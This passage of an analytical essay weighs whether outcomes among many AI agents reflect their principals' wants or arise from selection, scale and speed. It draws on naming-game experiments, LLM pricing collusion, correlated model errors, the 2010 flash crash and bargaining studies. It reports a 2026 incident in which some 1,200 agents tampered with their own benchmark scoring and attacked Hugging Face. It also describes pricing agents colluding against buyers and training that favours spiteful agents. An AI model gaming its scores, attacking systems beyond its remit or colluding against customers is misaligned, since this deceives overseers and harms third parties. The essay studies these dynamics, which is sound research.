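| 25% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.01 |

The last row would include a company that took twice as long over each round of investment because it had to wait for people to approve its plans.

A large initial share of the economy protects slower-growing groups only for a while. Suppose groups with human oversight own 99 percent of the economy and grow half as fast as the remaining 1 percent. When the fast group has grown 10,000-fold, the slow groups have grown 100-fold and own just under half. After another 10,000-fold growth by the fast group, the slow groups own about 1 percent. By contrast, a one-time cost, such as a tenth of their wealth to make their AI faithful, leaves people with nine-tenths of their share however long growth continues.

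Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano is therefore about what kind of disadvantage comes from serving human values. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He thought that ignoring them would give a larger advantage early on, while several powers were racing to build advanced AI, and that the losers might not survive into the long run. Neither measured this early advantage. It would be small if people could set general aims and let faithful agents handle the rest, as Greenblatt proposed, and large if people had to understand each decision first.

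A shrinking share of wealth also need not be a catastrophe. Someone whose wealth has grown 100-fold can live very well next to someone whose wealth has grown 10,000-fold, unless the richer person can outbid them for farmland or seize it. Christiano thought the most obvious dangers were a scramble for space with insecure property rights, and war between blocs that saved at different rates.

### Values that compete better than others

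Even agents that served their principals at no extra cost would leave a problem if some principals' values were better suited to competition than others'. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, where he separates work from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard does the work, but the work serves the parent's love for the children. Carlsmith says biological humans will almost certainly be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but human values could still compete if capable AI worked on their behalf.

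Carlsmith complains that people often confuse two ways in which competition could still go badly. One is exemplified by an arms race, where all the parties would prefer smaller arsenals and so have a reason to reach an agreement. The other is harder to resolve because one competitor is happy with how things are going. It arises when strategy-stealing fails, meaning that people with good values can't copy a winning strategy without losing what they care about.

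His main example is a "locust", a value system whose only goal is to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy would let someone reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner, the locusts would burn it and move on. People who wanted to live in the galaxy wouldn't, and neither would a machine whose goal was to turn it into paperclips, since it would need the material. The people and the paperclip machine could agree not to burn galaxies, but they have nothing to offer the locusts, who like burning galaxies.

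In more ordinary cases, a competitor may gain an advantage because it is willing to lie or exploit people, doesn't care whether its successors share its values, or never stops to ask whether it is making a mistake. Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantages that all these cases create for rivals from the burden of getting AI to do what someone wants, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The disadvantages come from what people want AI to do, so better alignment wouldn't remove them.

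The usual answer, he says, is to prevent or restrict the competition. How urgent that is depends on facts not yet established, such as whether a civilisation in space could defend itself using few resources. If it could, the locusts might reach the empty galaxies first but couldn't take the occupied ones. One person who responded to the argument guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value.

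Locusts are a difficult case for both views of what faithful agents do together. If somebody wants endless growth and has an agent that delivers it, that person gets exactly what they wanted, which can be described as a victory for one side in a conflict. But the victory might have little to do with how many people wanted it or how powerful they were at the start. In the earlier calculation, a group with 1 percent of the economy came to own half of it and then nearly all of it. The result would have been the same if most of the other 99 percent had wanted something different, such as better schools instead of better hospitals, as long as it slowed their growth equally. It depended on a few people wanting growth above all and nobody restraining them. Selection does give the outcome a direction here, but only if the difference in growth rates lasts and the majority fails to act while it still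 can.

### Why relative success favours spite

Selection usually compares competitors with one another, so an agent can do well by making others do worse. Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus the total number of units they produce. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and both earn 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output.

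If one company now makes 5, the price drops to 3, and it earns 15 while its rival earns 12. The move is spiteful, since the company gives up 1 to reduce its rival's profit by 4, but it also makes the company the more profitable of the two. If the rival copies it, each makes 5 and earns 10. If one then goes up to 6, it earns 6 and the other earns 5. When the other copies that too, the price reaches zero and neither earns anything. The economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that when firms imitate the most profitable firm and occasionally experiment, a market like this moves to the competitive price. Customers benefit here, but the same logic applies to sabotage or lawsuits, which benefit hardly anyone.

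A faithful agent that understood the market would tell its company not to copy its rival. If the rival makes 5 units, the company earns 12 by staying at 4 and 10 by also making 5. This advice would stop the slide if the companies were free to ignore which of them earned more. It wouldn't help if investors moved their money to the higher earner, or if the richer company could buy the other.

Harming a single rival is less likely to improve an agent's relative position when there are more competitors. If an agent in a population of *N* gives up *c* of its own result to reduce one rival's by *d*, the average falls by (*c* + *d*)/*N*. The agent gains on the average only if *d* is more than *N* − 1 times *c*. With two competitors, the rival's loss only has to be larger than the agent's. With a hundred, it has to be more than 99 times as large, because the other 98 competitors benefit from the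 harm without giving anything up. Spite against a single rival should therefore be rare in large open markets and more of a danger between two superpowers or a few giant companies. If the act reduces every rival's result by *d*, however, the agent gains on the average whenever *d* is larger than *c*, however many rivals there are.

Developers could unintentionally select for spite. If they train several agents in a shared environment and keep whichever scores highest, an agent that lowers the others' scores is more likely to be kept. Developers might not be able to predict exactly which goals it will develop, but they could predict that these will sometimes include making others fail. An agent that had won in many such environments might even have learned a general rule of identifying its counterpart's goals and obstructing them. Developers can remove this pressure by scoring each agent against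 a fixed standard instead of against the others. Customers choosing between two companies have no reason to use a fixed standard instead of comparing the two.

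## Effects of scale and speed

Selection changes which agents and firms exist. The number of agents and their speed may also affect collective results when the agents and firms stay the same, because a thousand agents can settle into habits that two would not, and fast agents can react to one another before any principal notices. The evidence comes from experiments on groups of language models and from the longer history of automated pricing and share trading.

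### How groups of agents settle on a name

In the *naming game*, players meet in random pairs and each tries to say the same name as the other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play it. Each agent picked one letter from a list of ten. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions described a game with one partner and never mentioned a group.

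The groups nevertheless agreed. With three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by the fifteenth round, but the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though any letter would have earned the same points. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents showed no significant preference for either letter on their first move, yet the groups settled on M more often.

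The cause was how agents responded to their earlier results. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched on its first move repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and one that failed to match switched 97.3 percent of the time. Agents treated the letters alike until the third move, when those that had failed twice began to favor M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Across the likely histories, agents chose M 56 percent of the time on this move. That made M a slightly safer guess for their partners, and the advantage grew. Asking a single agent for its first choice would not have revealed this bias.

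Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to convert a group that had already agreed. The share needed ranged from 2 percent of the group, or about one agent in 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreed on the weaker letter drifted to the stronger one without any added agents.

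### What changes as the group grows

Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues used simple simulated agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). The agents chose between two words, such as "man" and "woman", and the researchers tried eleven such pairs. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, and the simulated agents chose words with those probabilities.

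Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose as group size increased, from 63 percent in the smallest groups shown to 72, 98 and then 100 percent. Above a threshold size, which was two agents for one pair of words and about 10,000 for another, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

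This is the kind of evidence the autonomy view needs, though on a small scale. Large groups reach the same outcome through different random histories, and some return to it after someone has moved them away. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes that, above the threshold, the shared word no longer counts as a norm, because by the paper's criteria a norm must be able to turn out differently when the same conditions are repeated. It also notes that the agreement itself is unsurprising, since rewarding players for matching is already known to produce conventions.

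The direction depends on who meets whom as well as on how many agents there are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the agents settled on the same word in most runs on every network. But large GPT-4o groups settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other, and usually on "he" when each agent had only four fixed partners. The position of a stubborn minority also mattered. On the network with the most uneven spread of contacts, the stubborn agents had to make up 35 percent of the group if they had the fewest contacts, 16 percent if they were scattered at random, and only 3 percent if they had the most contacts.

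If each agent had a principal, that principal would have wanted points and not cared about the letter. No principal would have disagreed with another or lost by the result. The conflict view can explain why the groups agreed on a letter, since agreement earned points, but principals' wants and bargaining power can't explain why they settled on M rather than Q. This slightly supports the autonomy view. The support is limited because principals with a real reason to prefer Q could have told their agents so, and nobody has tested whether the groups would still have settled on M.

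Populations of this size now exist outside simulations. Passaro and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to tamper with their own benchmark's scoring, which led to a successful cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. These agents had one principal, so the outcome was not a conflict between principals. But agents that tamper with their own scores are hardly faithful, which makes the case weak evidence of what faithful agents would do.

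### Whether the agents were only remembering

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg doubt that the naming game reveals anything new. They argue that the game's code makes agreement likely, because after a match it cuts an agent's list of words down to the one that worked. They also argue that language models were trained on research about such games and may be reproducing its results. They gave 14 models the same instructions and asked what the set-up resembled. Most of the answers identified a coordination game and included the rule that one should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would end up agreeing.

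Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had described a game between two players. When asked, every model they tested reported having a single opponent. Two players who stick with their first match do well, but in a group this strategy would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. Agents that merely followed what they remembered should also have ignored a stubborn minority, and Llama 3.1 groups should not have abandoned a letter that was working.

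The reply works well against the claim that the agents were following a known script, because the idea that M beats Q isn't in any textbook. It is less effective against the broader objection that what the agents had in common came from their training, since all the agents in each of these groups were copies of the same model.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

This suggests a third explanation, which requires neither conflict among the principals nor selection among agents. If every agent uses the same model, they all share its quirks, and the outcome traces back to the developer. For example, single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings on the pair "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". The principals' instructions were the same in each case, and only the model differed.

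Shared mistakes have more serious effects than shared letters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents with the same model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they erred independently and 1 that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

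10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

The ten agents' market was right 67.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than a single agent working alone, which was right 70.2 percent of the time.

Principals could try to avoid this by choosing different models, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

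They also simulated employers that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random and independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power 20). When each employer used a language model picked at random, the figure was around 20 percent. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case every employer should rank them low. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excessive agreement can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the assumption about how often independent models would agree, or the set of models and questions.

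Where such an effect is real, it is a problem for both views. If 20 employers reject a suitable applicant because of one shared mistake, the applicant was not in conflict with them, since each employer wanted good staff. Competition did not push the employers toward rejecting this person either. The developer caused the mistake unintentionally and could correct it by retraining the model. A defender of the autonomy view might reply that employers share the model's errors because competition drives them all to the best model. Selection would then be a cause of the sharing, but it would not determine what the errors are.

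### Groups that hold opinions against their own leaning

A shared leaning does not always decide what a group does. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed one agent at a time what all the others in its group thought and asked it to pick between two opinions. They tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions, and one formula fitted nearly all the results. The chance that an agent backs opinion A is

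½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Here *m* is the share of the group backing A minus the share backing B, *h* is the model's own bias toward A, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent backs A 60 percent of the time. But if 90 percent of the group backs B, the same agent backs A only 6 percent of the time. A group that starts with a large majority for B will therefore keep it, with about 96 percent backing B, even though its members would have chosen A from an even start. If *h* is 0.3 instead, agents in an evenly divided group back A 77 percent of the time, and this stronger leaning brings the whole group back to A.

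More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs tested on Google's model Gemma 3 fell in the range where a group could get stuck, compared with about 30 percent for ChatGPT. Temporary pressure sometimes caused a group to get stuck. In one experiment, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 and later left, and the group kept the opinion they had brought. The paper's abstract refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is not small relative to a group of 50. On another question, renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

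In this paper, "misalignment" means that a group departs from the position it would reach from an even start, which need not be what any principal wants. The result is still relevant because the group's final opinion depends on its history, even when no agent remembers that history. Principals who asked for each agent's honest view would get answers that repeat the opinion of an earlier majority. But a group that can settle on either of two positions has no single direction, so the result is better evidence that scale can preserve a chance outcome than that it gives the group a goal.

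At least one experiment found weaker conformity. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents on a grid responded only to their neighbours, and in all three models tested, the model's own bias outweighed the neighbours' influence. The paper recommends treating agreement among such agents as the amplified opinion of one agent. If this result is typical, shared models explain most of what looks like group behaviour.

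### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing is a better test, because the people behind the agents have something to gain and lose. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and when one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs before returning to the high price. But they took so long to learn that it was doubtful real firms would use them.

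Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or that the other seller was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The same happened with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

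The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Agents whose instructions repeated that profit was what mattered earned nearly as much as a single monopolist would have. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more charged less, though still more than under competition. The first group wrote more often in their plans about avoiding a price war, which suggests a reason for the difference. To check whether these words affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price, by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup.

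Speed matters because undercutting is profitable only until rivals respond. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies a market with four sellers in which each earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive one. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price to 1.50 earns 0.34 per period until the others react. It gains 0.14 per period, and a price war afterwards would cost it 0.12 per period. If the others take ten periods to react, the seller gains 1.4, and a war would have to last about twelve periods to cancel that gain. If they react after one period, two periods of war are more than enough. Agents that check prices every few minutes can therefore keep prices high without discussing it, because each can see that it would gain almost nothing from a cut.

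Real markets are messier than these simulations, and researchers have tested in several studies whether the high prices persist under more realistic conditions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in experiments with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to do so over a short one.

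| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Lee's experiment, which used the cheapest models from four companies, suggests that adding a fourth seller does not necessarily lower prices. In markets with four copies of the same model, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit a monopolist could earn, Gemini 72 percent, and DeepSeek 24 percent. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini tended to set a high price that the others slightly undercut, and it then earned less than they did. When a rival undercut it in a settled market, Gemini responded only about one time in five.

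Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that in places with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### Whose will a high price expresses

The sellers wanted profit and got it at the buyers' expense, which is a conflict in the ordinary sense. The sellers' wants explain the outcome well, since the extra charge disappeared when both sellers in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues cared only about the short term. So far the conflict view fits the evidence very well, provided that it counts the buyers, who had no agents of their own. Giving them agents might not help. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of the agents that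 shop for people.

Even so, the sellers may not have wanted to collude. Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks a model whether it would lead them into a cartel. When they put this question to ChatGPT, it answered no. Several merchants could receive this assurance, act in good faith, and still overcharge their customers. In terms of the earlier distinction, the high price serves what each merchant wants, but none of them wished for that price.

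One of Lee's results fits the conflict view much less well. In markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above the monopoly price and never settled. Many buyers bought nothing, so the sellers captured none of the extra profit, and nobody gained. These sellers had the same instructions as the ones using Claude, and the difference came from the model. The result is best described as a coordination failure that the developer caused by accident.

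### How the law treats such prices

American courts have long allowed sellers to watch and match one another's prices, as long as they don't arrange it between themselves. Judges have been reluctant to order sellers to ignore prices they can plainly see, such as those on a neighbouring petrol station's sign. Lee notes that existing competition law generally requires an agreement, which leaves open whether it covers collusion by autonomous agents and who would be liable if no person intended it. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, wrote in 2020 that such cases may be "very difficult to prosecute", because firms may not know what strategy their software has learned.

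Enforcers have concentrated on what they can more easily prove. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, was about information sharing. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues support that approach, since prices fell when one seller could see less about the other. In 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior department official, told companies they need to understand their pricing technology and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This puts pressure on firms to supervise their agents but doesn't make a high price illegal by itself.

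If the law did forbid such prices, telling agents so would probably not be enough to prevent them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reproduced the main result of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were further from the monopoly level. A warning in the agents' instructions reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting the damages a seller could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and a new competitor lowered them further. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues similarly found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the agents' instructions did not.

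These remedies change what is profitable for sellers without changing their desire for profit. Defenders of the autonomy view recommend this sort of measure, but a defender of the conflict view can fairly call it an ordinary political victory for buyers over sellers.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the two market regulators' findings, which begin with a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at a target rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale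 would take.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold little at any time. They soon sold what they had bought, mostly to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, about 49 percent of all trading, while adding only about 200 contracts to their holdings.

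The fund's program could not distinguish trading among fast traders from real demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would aim to sell 900 a minute. If fast traders then passed the same contracts around until the count reached 20,000, it would aim to sell 1,800 a minute, although no new buyer had appeared. Selling thus produced more trading, which led the program to sell more. The disruption spread from the E-mini to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a penny.

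At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came in and the price began to rise. By about 3 p.m. most shares were trading at sensible prices again, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

The fund wanted insurance and the fast traders wanted small, safe profits. Both aims were ordinary, and the fast traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. Bart Chilton, a commissioner of the futures regulator, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Before the big sale started, investors were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were having trouble finding buyers.

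Simple programs like these don't try to do what anyone wants, so they are not faithful in Christiano's sense. A more capable agent might have noticed that the price was collapsing and stopped to ask the fund. But each program did roughly what its owner had set it up to do, and together they produced a result that none of the owners would have chosen. A five-second pause ended the collapse, though nobody had been persuaded of anything and no program had been changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the remedy is to settle people's differences.

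The crash gives the autonomy view little support either. Prices returned to their earlier level, so the collapse was a temporary disturbance. It had a mechanism, as a traffic jam does, but it was not moving the market toward any particular outcome. The crash does show that coordination can fail too quickly for people to correct it. The automated war that Critch and Clifton imagine would also move too quickly for people to correct, and no exchange could cancel the results afterwards.

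### The race for speed and trading in batches

The flash crash lasted minutes, but trading firms have been competing on speed for decades. On most exchanges a computer handles orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and news on another market makes the share worth £10.05. Other firms hurry to accept the old offer while the seller hurries to withdraw it. If a firm accepts in time, it makes 5 pence, and a firm that arrives a millionth of a second later gets nothing.

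Ordinary trading records list only successful orders, so they don't show which traders lost a race. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* notes that this makes it hard to know there was a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, they found about one race per minute for each share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20 percent of all trading.

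The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. But there were so many races that together they acted like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimated that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 percent, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's share markets. Six firms accounted for over 80 percent of the wins and losses.

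Each firm tries to make money by being slightly faster than the others. If every firm became twice as fast, the same firms would win the same races, but all would have paid for new equipment. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that the leading firms may still profit and other investors bear much of the cost. Blocking one way to gain an advantage would probably not end the race. A cable laid between Chicago and New York in 2010 cut the round trip for a message from 16 to 13 thousandths of a second, and microwave links were soon faster still.

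In 2015 Budish and fellow economists Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a different market rule, called *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them together at a single price. Orders within a batch would count as simultaneous.

This would remove the race in two ways. First, a tiny lead would hardly ever matter. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster gains only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before a batch closes. With batches of a tenth of a second, that happens about one time in 10,000. Second, firms that learned the news in time would have to compete on price. In the example, the seller would usually have time to withdraw the £10.00 offer. If it didn't, several firms would want the share and would bid the price up to nearly £10.05, so the 5 pence would go to the seller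 rather than to the fastest firm.

If exchanges matched orders in batches, every trader would still want what it wanted before. The race depends on a rule that rewards whoever arrives first, by any margin, and it would persist if new firms replaced all the current ones, as long as they also sought profit. The case therefore favours the autonomy view's emphasis on the conditions of competition over explanations based on particular traders' wills. But greed for small profits is still part of the cause, and exchanges have an interest in keeping the rule because they sell fast connections and space for computers next to their own, both of which would be much less valuable with batches. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had matched orders every few seconds, moved to continuous trading in 2020.

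## Observations that would tell the two views apart

When a stock exchange switches between continuous trading and batches, it changes the conditions of competition but leaves the traders' wants alone. If the race for speed then stops, those conditions were sustaining it. Researchers could vary other things in the same way, one at a time. The conflict view and the autonomy view make different predictions for six such tests:

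| Test | Conflict view | Autonomy view |
|---|---|---|
| **Change what principals want** | The outcome changes too | The outcome stays much the same |
| **Change speed, number, model or selection rule** | Little changes, except who has more bargaining power | The outcome changes, though everyone wants what they wanted before |
| **Offer an enforceable agreement** | The outcome ends if principals want it to | It comes back another way |
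| **Disturb the outcome** | It returns only while the wants behind it remain | It returns even after wants have changed |
| **Ask faithful agents beforehand** | They foresee it and warn | They miss it, or their warnings make no difference |
| **Look for outcomes that every informed principal rejects** | These end once people can bargain | Some persist anyway |

### How to run the tests fairly

Suppose the owners of the accounting firms that stopped reading tax returns come to care far more about accuracy, while clients, prices and software stay the same. If people start reading returns again, the owners' wants were what mattered. If they don't, a defender of the conflict view can still point to the clients, who like cheap returns. A fair test therefore has to change the wants of everyone whose choices affect the outcome.

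Researchers could instead keep the principals' wants fixed and change how fast the agents work, how many there are, which model they use, or which firms grow and close. Under the conflict view, these changes could have some effect, because a better model gives its principal more bargaining power, but they should mostly move money from one principal to another. If a change left nearly all the principals worse off, it would need a different explanation.

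An agreement needs an enforcer, or the test will only show whether firms keep their promises. The platform that hosts the agents could enforce it, acting as the mediator that Madmon and Tennenholtz propose. If an eleventh firm then opens and skips the reading, one side will say that the agreement left out a principal, and the other will say that competition undermined it. Researchers can prevent this dispute by deciding in advance who may enter and giving newcomers a vote.

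Disturbing an outcome to see whether it comes back gives weak evidence by itself. If a regulator makes the firms read every return for a year and they stop reading them as soon as the year ends, both views can explain it, since nobody's wants have changed. It would be more informative if the firms went back to leaving returns unread after those wants had changed, or if the practice came back in another form, such as paying someone to sign returns unread.

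When researchers ask agents for forecasts, they should count false alarms as well as misses, because an agent that always predicted disaster would never miss one. Even a correct warning doesn't show which view is right, because people may go ahead anyway, as the board does when Critch's automated chief executive warns it.

The last test requires principals to know how the outcome came about and what they would have to give up for the alternative. For example, asking drivers whether they would pay a toll to get rid of traffic reveals more than asking whether they dislike it, since most say they do.

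### Telling autonomy from a failure to coordinate

An ordinary coordination failure can pass several of these tests for autonomy. When every diner's agent books a table at every restaurant in town, restaurants end up empty. This result survives a change in the diners' taste from Italian food to Thai, and it depends on how fast the agents can make bookings. If someone cancels all the bookings, the agents will make them again. Every informed diner would reject the result, yet the only thing pushing the town toward it is each diner's wish to keep options open.

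The best way to tell the two views apart is to see what happens under an enforceable agreement. If a booking system that allows each person one table ends the trouble for good, the diners only lacked a way to coordinate. If tables keep going empty for new reasons, even though every diner wants the limit to work and none is trying to get around it, they have more than a coordination problem.

Researchers can also change the selection rule by replacing failed firms with copies of randomly chosen firms instead of copies of the most profitable ones, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* did with its prompts. A coordination failure should persist after this change because the remaining firms face the same incentives, while an outcome produced by selection should fade. Changing the agents' speed or number is less useful, since either can make coordination harder without pushing the outcome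 in a particular direction.

### The same goal with different people

Nobody has run all six tests on one market, but several experiments come close to running the first two. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used car, a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the two agents had $4,000 to divide if they agreed on a price. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and one for selling, and could try them out as often as they liked.

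The participants' bonus depended only on how much their agents gained. Someone whose agents gained $2,500 as seller and $1,500 as buyer would get a bonus of $2. Other participants bargained directly with each other over the same car.

If the agents were neutral tools, the results should have differed only through chance in the model's output, because everyone was pursuing the same goal. But the results varied at least as much as those of people bargaining directly, and the variation depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' measured traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 percent of the variation, and the content of the instructions explained 63 percent. The agents had no information about these traits. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, adds that the gender gap was the reverse of the one between people bargaining directly,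 who most often split the gain evenly. Better models made little difference.

The results therefore trace back to individual people, as the conflict view predicts, but not to differences in what those people wanted. They partly reflect people's skill at getting an agent to pursue their goals, which Imas and colleagues call *machine fluency*. A defender of the conflict view could count this skill as a kind of bargaining power. A direct test of whether people's wants affect the results would pay some participants for something else, such as a quick sale or an even split, and check whether prices changed accordingly. Bronevetsky expects results to vary much more when principals' preferences differ, and less once developers train agents specifically to negotiate.

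*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which instructions also mattered. Agents designed by 278 people took part in 180,098 negotiations, and GPT-4.5 scored their instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points in the deals they reached. Dominant agents got better terms but failed to reach a deal more often. A principal who looked only at completed deals would therefore overestimate how well dominance works, and if many principals made that mistake, more negotiations would fail. However, the participants chose their own styles, so warm instructions may also have been better written in other ways.

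### The same wants with different agents

In every run of Anthropic's market for its employees, the agents' instructions came from the same interviews, so the people's wants stayed the same while the model changed. Two runs used both Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Items that sold once through each model sold for $3.64 more on average with Opus. For example, Opus offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku offered it for $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell an item, but that difference was not statistically significant.

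Participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' results. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. People may accept a poor result only because they have never seen a better one, so a study that looks for outcomes principals reject could miss poor results.

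Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, but the seller's asking price apparently had one. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more for the items they sold, almost entirely because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Buyers who gave it paid no less than other buyers.

Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its findings and those of Imas and colleagues. Participants in the car experiment wrote a whole strategy and tested it for money, while Anthropic's employees spent less than ten minutes in an interview, which may be why the employees' instructions mattered less. Neither study measured an outcome that hurt everyone, so the advantage of having Opus fits the conflict view.

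Anthropic also couldn't observe how much 19 ping-pong balls were worth to anybody. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning values. Three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours. If a red chip is worth 20 cents to its owner and 90 cents to another player, the owner gains 30 cents by swapping it for the other player's green chip, and the other player gains 40 cents.

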